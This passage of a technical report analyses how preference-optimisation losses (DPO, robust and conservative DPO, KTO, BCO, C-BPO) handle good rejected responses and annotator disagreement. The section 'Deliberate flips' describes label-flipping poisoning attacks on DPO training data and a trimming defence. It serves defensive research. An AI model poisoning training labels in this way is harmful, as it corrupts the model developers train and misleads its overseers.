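It's an easy mistake to make. Tate, Sugiyama and Uchida (2026), in *Binary Classification from Coupled Pairwise Labels*, put every pair in order and drop none, yet use Feng and colleagues' weights and describe the estimate as unbiased. If every example is clearly positive or clearly negative, their set-up is the swapped case. At p = 0.8 the borrowed weights then make errors on negatives count 1.5 times as much, relative to errors on positives, as they should. (They also shift the estimate by a constant, which has no effect on training.)

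The negative weights compensate for good responses that were rejected and bad ones that were chosen. For example, the network would otherwise be penalized for classifying the good responses among the rejected as good, and the −0.4 offsets that penalty. As in PU learning, negative terms let a flexible network push the estimated loss below zero, and Feng and colleagues prevent this in a similar way. They separate the terms that estimate the loss on good examples from those that estimate the loss on bad ones, then apply a floor of zero or an absolute value to each group's total.

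The estimate for bad responses also becomes very sensitive to error when nearly all responses are good. At p = 0.8, the average for bad responses is three times the rejected average minus twice the chosen average. At p = 0.99, it is 50.5 times the rejected average minus 49.5 times the chosen average, so an error of one percentage point in either average changes the result by about 50 points. The formula is still unbiased, but a useful estimate requires an enormous number of pairs.

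### The ranking survives, but the threshold is lost

Some things can be learned from comparisons without knowing p at all. Consider a response that is acceptable with probability q, judging by everything one can see about it, and compare it with a random response to the same prompt. If it is acceptable, it beats a bad opponent and has an even chance against a good one, so it wins with probability (1 − p) + p/2. If it is bad, it loses to a good opponent and has an even chance against a bad one, so it wins with probability (1 − p)/2. Averaging the two cases with weights q and 1 − q gives

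P(chosen) = (1 − p + q)/2.

A response's chance of winning rises with q, so ordering responses by their chance of winning also orders them by their chance of being acceptable. This is true even though the chosen and rejected piles each contain both kinds of response. Annotator errors weaken the relationship but don't reverse it as long as annotators get more than half of the mixed pairs right. With a flip rate of ε, each point of q adds 1/2 − ε points to the chance of winning instead of half a point.

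But the formula depends only on the difference between q and p. A response that wins half of its comparisons has q equal to p, so its probability of being acceptable is 80% if the base rate is 80%, and 20% if the base rate is 20%. This is the same missing constant as in the Bradley-Terry model, expressed here in probabilities.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved a more general version, which covers any two piles that mix the same positives and negatives in different proportions. If the share of negatives in the "positive" pile and the share of positives in the "negative" pile add up to less than one, a case that is more likely to be positive is also more likely to come from the "positive" pile. For preference pairs at p = 0.8, the two shares are 4% and 64%, so the condition holds.

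They also found that one can optimize two measures of a classifier's performance without knowing the shares. The first is the balanced error, the plain average of the error rates on positives and on negatives. The second is the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Contamination pulls the AUC toward one half but doesn't change which classifier is best. At p = 0.8, even a classifier that separates good from bad perfectly would score a random chosen response above a random rejected one only 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Optimizing the ordinary error rate generally requires knowing something about the contamination or the base rate. Wang and colleagues likewise found that choosing between trained PU classifiers by accuracy requires the base rate, while choosing by AUC does not.

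The simplest classifier treats chosen responses as good and rejected ones as bad, then passes any response with a more than 50% chance of winning. By the formula above, it passes a response only if q is greater than p. At p = 0.8, it fails a response that has a 75% chance of being acceptable. It makes errors on responses whose quality is hard to tell, but it classifies clear cases correctly, because a certainly good response wins 60% of the time and a certainly bad one wins 10%.

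Feng and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers fit this account. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, the simple method was as accurate as their weighted one when p was 0.5, and far less accurate otherwise:

| Base rate | Chosen = good, rejected = bad | Feng and colleagues' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| 0.8 | 73.1% | 89.9% |

With deep networks, the simple method failed even at p = 0.5. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 it reached 47%, while the weighted method with absolute values reached 71%. A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because the threshold is correct at p = 0.5. Feng and colleagues attribute the simple method's unstable results to overfitting. The weighted method also had an advantage in all these tests, because the researchers generated the contaminated piles from their own formulas instead of collecting comparisons from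 people.

### Where preference data breaks the assumptions

Placing the threshold requires knowing p, the share of examples that are good, and comparisons alone generally don't reveal it. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating p from the share of pairs that survive their filter. That share is 84% at both p = 0.8 and p = 0.2, so one still has to know whether most examples are good. Preference datasets don't allow even this estimate, because no pairs are filtered out.

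Asking annotators for more information doesn't necessarily help. Tate and colleagues add a label for whether the two members of a pair belong to the same class, but the share of same-class pairs is 68% whether the proportion of positive items, p, is 0.8 or 0.2. *Binary Classification with Confidence Difference* (2023) replaces the ordering with the difference between the two items' probabilities of being positive, but a difference of 0.3 could mean 0.9 against 0.6, or 0.4 against 0.1.

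In theory, p can still be found from comparisons alone if some responses are certainly good and others certainly bad. The chances of winning then run from 10% to 60% at p = 0.8, and from 40% to 90% at p = 0.2, so p can be worked out from the range. Menon and colleagues estimate contamination from a range of this kind. *A General Framework for Learning from Weak Supervision* (2024) describes a method that learns from comparisons without being given the base rate. On CIFAR-100, another image dataset, it beat the best earlier method, which did use the base rate, by about 10 points.

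Annotators choosing between two good responses pick the clearer, shorter or more thorough one. The best responses therefore win nearly always and the worst almost never, whatever proportion of responses are good. The range of win rates could indicate that proportion only if annotators chose at random between two good responses.

A rough value may be good enough in some cases. Lu and colleagues misstated the shares of positives in the two piles by up to 20%, and the error rate for sorting handwritten digits into odd and even stayed between 2.30% and 2.35% when the true shares were 90% and 10%. But a digit is nearly always clearly odd or clearly even, so a classifier can put its threshold almost anywhere between the two groups. Responses to an open-ended question can fall anywhere between excellent and useless, so a misplaced threshold misjudges those near it.

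#### One base rate for many prompts

The calculations so far used a single p, but some prompts are easier than others. Suppose that on half of the prompts the model's responses are always acceptable, and on the other half they are acceptable 60% of the time. The average is still 0.8. On the easy prompts, every rejected response is acceptable, and on the harder ones 36% are, so the overall share is 68%, compared with 64% under a single p. The share of bad responses among chosen responses doubles from 4% to 8%.

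Differences between prompts add the variance of p to both figures. In the extreme case, the model always succeeds on 80% of prompts and always fails on the rest. So no pair is mixed, the chosen and rejected responses are both 80% good, and no method can learn anything about acceptability from the comparisons. HH-RLHF, which contains both harmless and hostile requests, is a milder case.

Comparisons also can't reliably rank responses to different prompts. A response wins half of its comparisons if every response to its prompt is good, and also if every response is bad. The ranking guarantee covers only responses to prompts with the same base rate of good responses, and one can't estimate a prompt's base rate from one pair without judging the responses.

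#### Good responses that lose are worse than good responses that win

The weights also depend on the assumption that good rejected responses are like good chosen ones, only fewer. This is a form of the random-selection assumption in PU learning. Preference data violates it by design, because an annotator choosing between two acceptable responses normally picks the better one.

Suppose the responses to a prompt are ranked by quality from 0 to 100, those above 20 are acceptable, and an annotator always picks the higher-ranked response in a pair. Then 80% of all responses are acceptable, and so are 64% of the rejected ones. But the acceptable responses that were rejected have an average rank of 47, compared with 69 for those that were chosen.

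A response's chance of winning now equals its rank, so the comparisons would be the same whether the line between bad and acceptable were at 20, 50 or 90. Even with a flawless annotator, the correct p and unlimited data, a classifier trained with the swapped weights would put the line at 35. It would fail all the responses between 20 and 35, almost a fifth of the acceptable ones. The simple method would put the line at 50 and fail 37.5% of the acceptable responses, so the correction removes only half of the error.

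Bekker and Davis describe a similar case in PU learning, in which positives that resemble negatives are less likely to be labeled. The ranking is preserved there, as it is in this model. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that it can also be preserved when label errors depend on the example, under conditions on how those errors vary. It is not preserved when annotators reward something other than acceptability. If they favor confident answers, one that confidently puts the boiling point at 50 °C may win more often than a hesitant answer that gives 100 °C, and its higher rank is then no evidence that it is acceptable.

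If the ranking is sound and p is known for the prompt, the weights are unnecessary. One can accept the top 80% of responses, which in the model puts the line at exactly 20. If p is unknown, one can look for the line by judging a few responses from different parts of the ranking individually. In the model, learning that the response at rank 25 is acceptable and the one at rank 15 is not would locate the line more closely than any number of further comparisons.

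## Annotator error and the corrections for flipped labels

Suppose two people label the boiling-point pair, and one picks A while the other picks B. Such a conflict, which researchers often call noise, can arise in three ways. One person may have clicked the wrong button. Both may have found the answers about equally good and picked almost at random. Or one may want a short answer and the other a thorough one, in which case each would make the same choice again.

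A label is mistaken only when the annotator slips. When two responses are nearly tied, the label carries little information, and when people really disagree, it is right for some of them and wrong for others. The usual corrections for noisy labels target slips, so their usefulness depends on how common slips are.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual labels behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5 in about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers took the difference between a person's two scores as that person's preference. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure,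 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to work out the likely causes, and often found more than one per pair. These were the most common:

| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
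|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| One style of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes give no reason to think the rejected response was bad. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Both can be acceptable, whichever one the annotator prefers.

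Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preference and not from annotator error. They have good evidence that preference plays a role but weaker evidence that error is rare. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, but no row covers slips by the annotators themselves. Someone who looks for a sensible reason behind a disagreement can usually find one, even if an annotator only clicked the wrong button.

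Slips are easier to spot when annotators explain their choices. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), annotators rated how well models' answers suit Arabic culture and gave a rationale for each rating. Among the 50 answers with the widest spread of ratings, only a few had a rating that its rationale didn't support. Three people had rated one of these few answers 1, 1 and 5.

Annotators can also disagree because their preferences consistently differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), agreement among people comparing model-written texts was barely above chance (0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But one annotator favored the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another preferred them overall only 37% of the time. Random picks would rarely produce such strong, opposite leanings. The annotators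 seem to have given different weight to qualities such as clarity and emotional immediacy.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two kinds of annotator in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. In 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. If all four people had the same preferences and made independent slips, each would have to choose the wrong winner at least 18% of the time to produce that many reversals. That error rate seems high, so near-ties or differences in taste probably account for much of the reversal.

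Jha also found that the two groups disagreed about as often when the competing models were closely matched (48%) as when they were far apart (51%). This is evidence against near-ties as the main cause, but it's weak, because a much better model can still give an answer that is only slightly better.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a flip rate of 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise. Disagreement rates can't confirm this range. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. These figures would mean error rates of 5% to 11% if both annotators in a pair made mistakes independently and equally often. But the annotators could also have disagreed without making any mistakes, because they had different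 ideas of what is unsafe.

### A majority can outvote a strong objection

Developers often combine several labels by majority vote, which removes the disagreement from the data. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 scores. It predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on the winner. The gap was almost as large, at 1.34 points, when annotators were most sharply split, with each response significantly preferred by at least one of them.

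*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which the response that wins most comparisons has the lower average reward. Everyone gives one response a reward of 0.5. The other gets a reward of 1 from 90% of people, but the remaining 10% find it offensive and give it −10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of the majority pick the offensive response 62% of the time and members of the minority almost never do. It therefore wins 56% of comparisons, although its average reward is −0.1. With enough labels, DPO would favor it. Taking the majority vote of five annotators would raise its win rate to 61%.

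In this example, the response that usually loses offends nobody, and the one that usually wins offends one person in ten. The votes don't show this, because the usual winner would also win 56% of the time if nobody objected to it and everyone preferred it by 0.24 points. Shirali and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to determine which response has the higher average reward.

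Knowing who gave each label helps. With two labels from each person, one can estimate how much people differ and partly correct DPO for it. With a label from every type of person on every pair, one can use a loss that leads to the policy with the best average reward, but this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues tested this loss on HH-RLHF pairs relabeled by three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The share of test pairs that the trained policy ranked in the same order as average reward rose from 67.4% with standard DPO to 71.7%.

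Averaging also treats one person's −10 and another person's 1 as if they were on the same scale. Shirali and colleagues consider how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question.

### The random-flip model

The classical model of label error is much simpler. Each example has one true label, which is recorded in reverse with a probability ε that is below one half and the same for every example. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) takes this model from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), a paper on classification, and applies it to preference pairs. For preference pairs, the true label is a draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so a minority vote is not an error, and ε covers only reversals of the label after it is drawn.

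Write L(w,l) for the DPO loss on a pair as recorded, −log σ(m), and L(l,w) for the loss with the two responses swapped, −log σ(−m). An earlier fix, conservative DPO, comes from a 2023 technical note by Eric Mitchell. It mixes the two losses:

(1 − ε) L(w,l) + ε L(l,w).

This is label smoothing, a common way to keep classifiers from becoming overconfident. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO subtracts the swapped loss instead:

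[(1 − ε) L(w,l) − ε L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε).

The robust loss is unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the true label. To check this, suppose the true order is w over l. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records it correctly and the loss is the formula above. With probability ε the responses are swapped, and so are the two L terms. The average is

[(1 − ε)² L(w,l) − ε(1 − ε) L(l,w) + ε(1 − ε) L(l,w) − ε² L(w,l)] / (1 − 2ε).

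The middle terms cancel, leaving L(w,l) times (1 − ε)² − ε². That factor equals 1 − 2ε, so the division leaves exactly L(w,l). The average of the conservative loss, by contrast, still contains a share of the swapped loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error of the trained policy, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. At a flip rate of ε, the bound is 1/(1 − 2ε) times the bound for clean labels, so the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. The result assumes that the flip rate is known and that the reference model produces sufficiently varied responses. For neural networks, their error bound doesn't shrink to zero as the data grows.

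In practice developers have to tune ε, and a wrong value changes what the model learns. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on a pair because their tastes differ, and no annotator makes a mistake. If the developer sets ε to 0.2, robust DPO treats the split as an 83% preference that labeling errors have reduced to 70%. Its target margin is then 1.61 instead of the correct 0.85. If the split is 80 to 20 or wider, the margin grows without limit. Setting ε from the rate at which annotators disagree would therefore train the model to ignore people in the minority.

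### How well the two losses work

In their first experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write movie reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in reward, then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO averaged a reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, standard DPO averaged 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83.

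They also trained on HH-RLHF without adding flips. With Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, standard DPO by 46% and conservative DPO by 39%. The comparison favors robust DPO slightly, because they picked ε = 0.1 as the best value for robust DPO and then used the same value for conservative DPO.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a newer test on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with a 1.5B-parameter Qwen model. They set the flip rate in both corrected losses to its true value. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model, so 50% means as good as that baseline.

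| Labels flipped | Standard DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Robust DPO recovers part of the performance lost to flipped labels, while conservative DPO makes the loss worse. The proof for robust DPO concerns an average over flips, so it is consistent with a partial recovery. In the theory for linear policies, robust DPO needs about six times as many pairs to match clean labels at a 30% flip rate, but the experiment used the same number of pairs for both.

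### What happens at a flip rate of 20%

Swapping the responses adds the margin m to the DPO loss, because −log σ(−m) = −log σ(m) + m. The conservative DPO loss is therefore the DPO loss plus εm, which penalizes large margins, and the robust DPO loss is the DPO loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε), which rewards them.

The following figures show how strongly a single label for A pushes the margin in A's favor. They were calculated for this report using the gradient formulas in *Provably Robust DPO*, with ε = 0.2.

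| Margin m | Standard DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Conservative DPO stops at a margin of log 4, about 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference. This prevents the unlimited growth that single labels cause under standard DPO. But with β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 still makes the odds of A against B about a million times what they were under the reference model.

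Robust DPO, by contrast, keeps widening the margin on a pair with one label at a steady rate, even where standard DPO would have nearly stopped. Its loss falls by at least a third of any increase in the margin, so it has no minimum.

In the boiling-point pair, suppose the one label favors A and the annotator really did prefer A. The label is correct, and B is still a good answer. All three losses lower B's probability relative to A's, and at the start of training robust DPO's gradient is 1.67 times as large as standard DPO's. Flip corrections help establish which response is better, but they don't estimate whether the loser is bad. When most responses are acceptable, even a perfect correction would leave most of the good losers labeled as rejected, because they lost to other good responses.

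A defender of the robust loss can reply that the extra force cancels out. Suppose A is the true winner and the dataset contains many copies of the pair, 20% of them flipped. At zero margin, 80% of the copies push toward A with a force of 0.83, and 20% push toward B with the same force. The average push per copy is 0.5 toward A, the same as standard DPO would apply with clean labels.

This holds if ε matches the true flip rate, if flips don't depend on the content, and if the network averages over the flipped and unflipped copies. A pair labeled once has no flipped copy, so the network can average only over other pairs that it treats alike, and a large network that memorizes individual pairs won't do so reliably. Even perfect cancellation only restores the standard DPO update, which doesn't depend on B's quality.

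### When the chance of a flip depends on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for instance when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate. A small logistic regression estimates it from the lengths of the responses, how probable the policy finds them, and their implicit rewards. If p is the policy's predicted probability that the recorded winner is truly preferred, the loss is

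−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)],

with ε now specific to the pair. Training alternates between updating the flip estimates and the policy.

At ε = 0.2, the push on the margin starts at 0.30, the same as in conservative DPO, but then fades toward zero without reversing. It also fades when the policy strongly contradicts the label, falling to 0.12 at a margin of −3, compared with 0.95 for standard DPO. If the estimated flip rate exceeds one half, the push changes direction and training treats the recorded loser as the winner.

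Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained a small model, Pythia-1B. At the 40% level, their method ordered 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for standard DPO, 53.9% for conservative DPO and 47.7% for robust DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method won 68.5% of comparisons against the starting model, about 12 points more than each of the other three. With Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, conservative DPO had a higher win rate than robust DPO at every flip rate, the reverse of the order in the random-flip experiments. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, robust DPO was ahead at three of the four flip rates. So robust DPO's unbiased loss doesn't reliably keep its advantage when flips depend on the pair.

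The test suited the new method because a logistic model of the same kind generated the flips, although the researchers limited their estimator to the length features to make the task harder. They had also removed nearly a third of the training pairs because the two scores were close, so the experiment covers reversed labels only on fairly clear pairs. On the full dataset with its original labels, the method's win rate was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for standard DPO.

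The theory is also partly circular. If the flip estimates are accurate, the trained policy matches the one that clean labels would produce, but the proof that those estimates converge assumes an accurate policy.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what any such method can detect. When the true reward gap d between two responses is known and the single label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible guess about whether it is reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^d). That is 50% for a tie, 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Identifying every flip among 20,000 pairs would require gaps of about 10, at which preferences are nearly unanimous. When a pair is close, one label isn't enough to tell whether the annotator made a mistake or preferred the lower-reward response.

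Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight from 1 (trust it) to 0 (reverse it), and lowers the weight only when the policy contradicts the label. In the UltraFeedback test, it won 53% to 55% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels, even with 30% of its labels flipped. But at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. It also won 52.8% with no added flips, so part of its advantage comes from something other than correcting added flips.

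A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well on average, although it applied its corrections to flipped and unflipped pairs alike. It sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) states that the hidden label it estimates is "not the quality of either response in isolation". The other methods don't measure that quality either. For example, if the policy agrees with the label on a pair of good responses, RW-DPO leaves the weight at 1 and trains on the pair exactly as standard DPO does.

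### Deliberate flips

An attacker who can change labels will pick the ones that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed a defense against this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. If a policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, flipping a label changes that pair's contribution to the gradient by a constant, β times the difference between the two responses' features. The defender can therefore compute the size of this change for every pair before training. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest changes, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips, and a softer version gives those pairs less weight. Neither version tries to find which labels were flipped.

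Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any attack that flips at most K labels can move the trained policy from the one DPO would learn from clean labels. The limit includes the effect of discarding good data. It assumes that training stays within a bounded region and that K is not too low.

They tested the defense on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest effect, Trim-K cut the distance from the clean-label policy (measured by KL divergence) from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This is the easiest case for the defense, because it removes exactly the pairs the attacker chose. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, trimming combined with a penalty on parameter changes left a distance of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. At smaller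 attack budgets, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than the attack.

The main experiments used a linear policy on fixed text features, so the results may not carry over to full language models. Trim-K also removes pairs because their responses differ greatly, whether or not the label is right. It aims to recover the policy that DPO would learn from clean labels, so even a perfect defense would lower the probability of a good response that was correctly labeled as the worse of the two.

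## Losses that treat rejected responses as unlabeled

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning can avoid penalizing good responses that lost a comparison. It treats rejected responses as unlabeled and subtracts the part of their loss that comes from good ones. The best-known losses for single responses instead assume that every rejected response is bad.

### A thumbs-up and a thumbs-down

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for feedback on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses shaped the loss function. Since most public datasets consist of pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair in two, so the boiling-point entry becomes answer A with a thumbs-up and answer B with a thumbs-down. They call this "a naive assumption" and expect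 a more careful split to work better.

Let s be a response's implicit reward minus a reference point. With KTO's default weights, the loss is

1 − σ(s) for a thumbs-up and 1 − σ(−s) for a thumbs-down.

The reference point is β times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from that model. Computing it exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-probability ratios, and use zero if the average is negative.

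BCO, or binary classifier optimization, uses the ordinary classification loss. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, give it as

−log σ(s) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(−s) for a thumbs-down,

with the reference point halfway between the average implicit reward of the thumbs-up responses and that of the thumbs-down ones. For a preference pair, the two terms always add up to more than the DPO loss, because σ(a)σ(b) is smaller than σ(a + b) and the reference point cancels in the sum. Lowering the BCO loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss.

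Neither reference point depends on whether the responses are good. Even if every response in the dataset is good, BCO's reference point lies between the chosen and rejected responses, and training still pushes the rejected ones down.

KTO also weights each kind of feedback separately, so a developer who distrusts the rejected label could lower the weight on thumbs-down examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it generally best to give thumbs-up examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of thumbs-down examples. But lowering the thumbs-down weight reduces the push against every rejected response, whether it is good or bad.

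### Why KTO ignores some rejected responses

KTO weights a response's gradient by σ(s)σ(−s), which is largest at s = 0 and shrinks as s moves away from 0. BCO's weight on a rejected response shrinks only when the response already scores far below the reference point.

| Score s of a rejected response | KTO's downward push | BCO's downward push |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
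| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Training has made a rejected response with a score of 3 much more likely despite its label, probably because it resembles many chosen responses. Its label may be wrong. KTO mostly ignores such a response, while BCO strongly lowers its probability. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update approaches zero at both extremes of the score, provided the gradient of the response's log-probability stays bounded. They note that KTO may also ignore correctly labeled examples that are hard to learn, and they suggest a lower β and longer training to reduce this.

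The protection comes late in training, if at all. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every score is zero and the loss pushes down every rejected response at full strength. With β at 0.1, a score of 3 means the response has become about e³⁰ times as probable relative to the reference point. Long responses can change that much, but a good rejected response won't unless many chosen responses resemble it.

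Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments suggest that the fading helps. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7B model, on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The model solved 53.5% of them when trained with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. Replacing KTO's curve with the logarithmic one, which doesn't fade for examples that contradict the policy, lowered KTO's result to 42.5%. Nobody counted mislabeled pairs or good rejected responses in this test, so the gain could have another cause.

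#### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other argument for KTO concerns pairs on which people disagree. Suppose 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. As shown earlier, DPO with β at 0.1 then converges to a policy whose odds of A against B are 58 times the reference model's. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, the trained policy will still produce B more often. They prove the general condition for this and show that a KTO update, with equal weights, always raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the other response.

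They count this as an advantage in the worst case, but for a both-good pair it can be a disadvantage. With the reference point held fixed, 60% of the copies push A's score up and 40% push it down with the same strength, so the net push is upward at every score. For B, it is downward at every score. These pushes fade but never balance, so KTO's ideal solution is to make B's score as low as possible because four people in ten preferred it instead of six. BCO would stop with A 0.41 above the reference point and B 0.41 below it. KTO is therefore less affected than BCO by isolated labels that look wrong, but it penalizes a good response more heavily for narrowly losing a vote.

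### Learning from the rejected side alone

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) were concerned that many chosen responses in safety data are themselves harmful, so that DPO teaches the model to imitate them. *Negating Negatives* therefore drops the chosen responses and assumes that every rejected label is correct. Simply removing the chosen responses from the DPO loss leaves only a term that lowers the probability of the rejected ones, and a model trained that way soon becomes useless.

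Their method, D2O, puts the model's own outputs where the chosen response used to be. The loss for a rejected response y_l is

−log σ( β · average of log(π(y_i)/π₋(y_i)) − β′ · log(π(y_l)/π₊(y_l)) ),

where the y_i are several responses sampled from the model at different stages of training. The two reference models can differ: π₋ is a more harmful one, such as the original model, and π₊ a more helpful one, such as the model from the previous round. The sampled responses act as anchors, which keep the model close to what it could already do. Averaging over them also limits the damage if one is harmful.

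Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Harmfulness, as scored by a reward model, fell from 1.36 to −4.27, compared with −1.02 for DPO on the original pairs. The helpfulness score also fell, from −11.86 to −13.17. DPO on the same rejected and self-generated responses kept helpfulness at −11.88 but reduced harmfulness only to −2.97.

D2O suits at least the part of PKU-SafeRLHF that Kumar and colleagues re-labeled, where their judge rated nearly all rejected responses unsafe. In HH-RLHF, the same judge rated 87% of the rejected responses safe, but D2O would treat them all as harmful.

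Duan and colleagues argue that positive-unlabeled (PU) learning can't be applied directly to alignment, because it works without negatives but needs known positives, and alignment lacks reliable ones. Later PU methods each get their positives from a source other than the chosen responses in preference pairs.

### Subtracting the good part of a mixed pile

Ma and colleagues wanted to train a model to write like a particular user. Their positive examples are texts by that user, and their unlabeled examples are texts by other users. Treating the unlabeled examples as bad teaches the model to avoid the other users' quirks, but also what they do well, such as summarizing an article accurately in its headline.

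Their loss, C-BPO, keeps BCO's two terms and applies the PU correction to the second. Write ℓ_good for −log σ(s) and ℓ_bad for −log σ(−s). The loss is

E_own[ℓ_good] + max(0, E_others[ℓ_bad] − α · E_own[ℓ_bad]) / (1 − α),

where α is the share of the mixed pile that is like the positives. The subtraction removes the part of the loss that this share is expected to cause, and the division rescales what is left.

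If p is 0.8 and annotators make no errors, the share of rejected responses that are acceptable, α, is 0.64. Suppose the average loss for calling a response bad is 0.9 on the rejected responses and 1.1 on the positives. The corrected term is then (0.9 − 0.64 × 1.1)/0.36, or 0.54. If the network grows more confident about the positives, and their average loss rises to 1.5 while the loss on the rejected responses stays at 0.9, the corrected term becomes (0.9 − 0.96)/0.36, which is negative. A negative value is a sign of memorization, so Kiryo and colleagues' correction sets the term to zero, and the network is no longer trained to call the rejected responses bad.

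Much of C-BPO's effect comes from the clipping. Until the clipping takes effect, the correction strengthens the downward push on every unlabeled response. At α = 0.64, dividing by 1 − α = 0.36 makes that push 2.8 times as strong as in BCO. The subtracted term also adds to the upward push on the positives, and when all scores are zero, as they are at the start of training, it strengthens that push by the same factor. The first C-BPO update is therefore a BCO update multiplied by 2.8.

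C-BPO and BCO differ later in training. If all texts in each pile have the same score and the reference point is midway between the two scores, C-BPO stops lowering the mixed pile's score when the gap between them reaches about 0.6. BCO would keep widening the gap.

#### Results against KTO and BCO

Ma and colleagues tested the methods with Mistral-7B on five writing tasks. The table gives ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words the model's text shares with what the user wrote. The first column is for ordinary fine-tuning on only the user's own texts.

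| Task | Own texts only | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Product reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Reddit posts | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Paper titles | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

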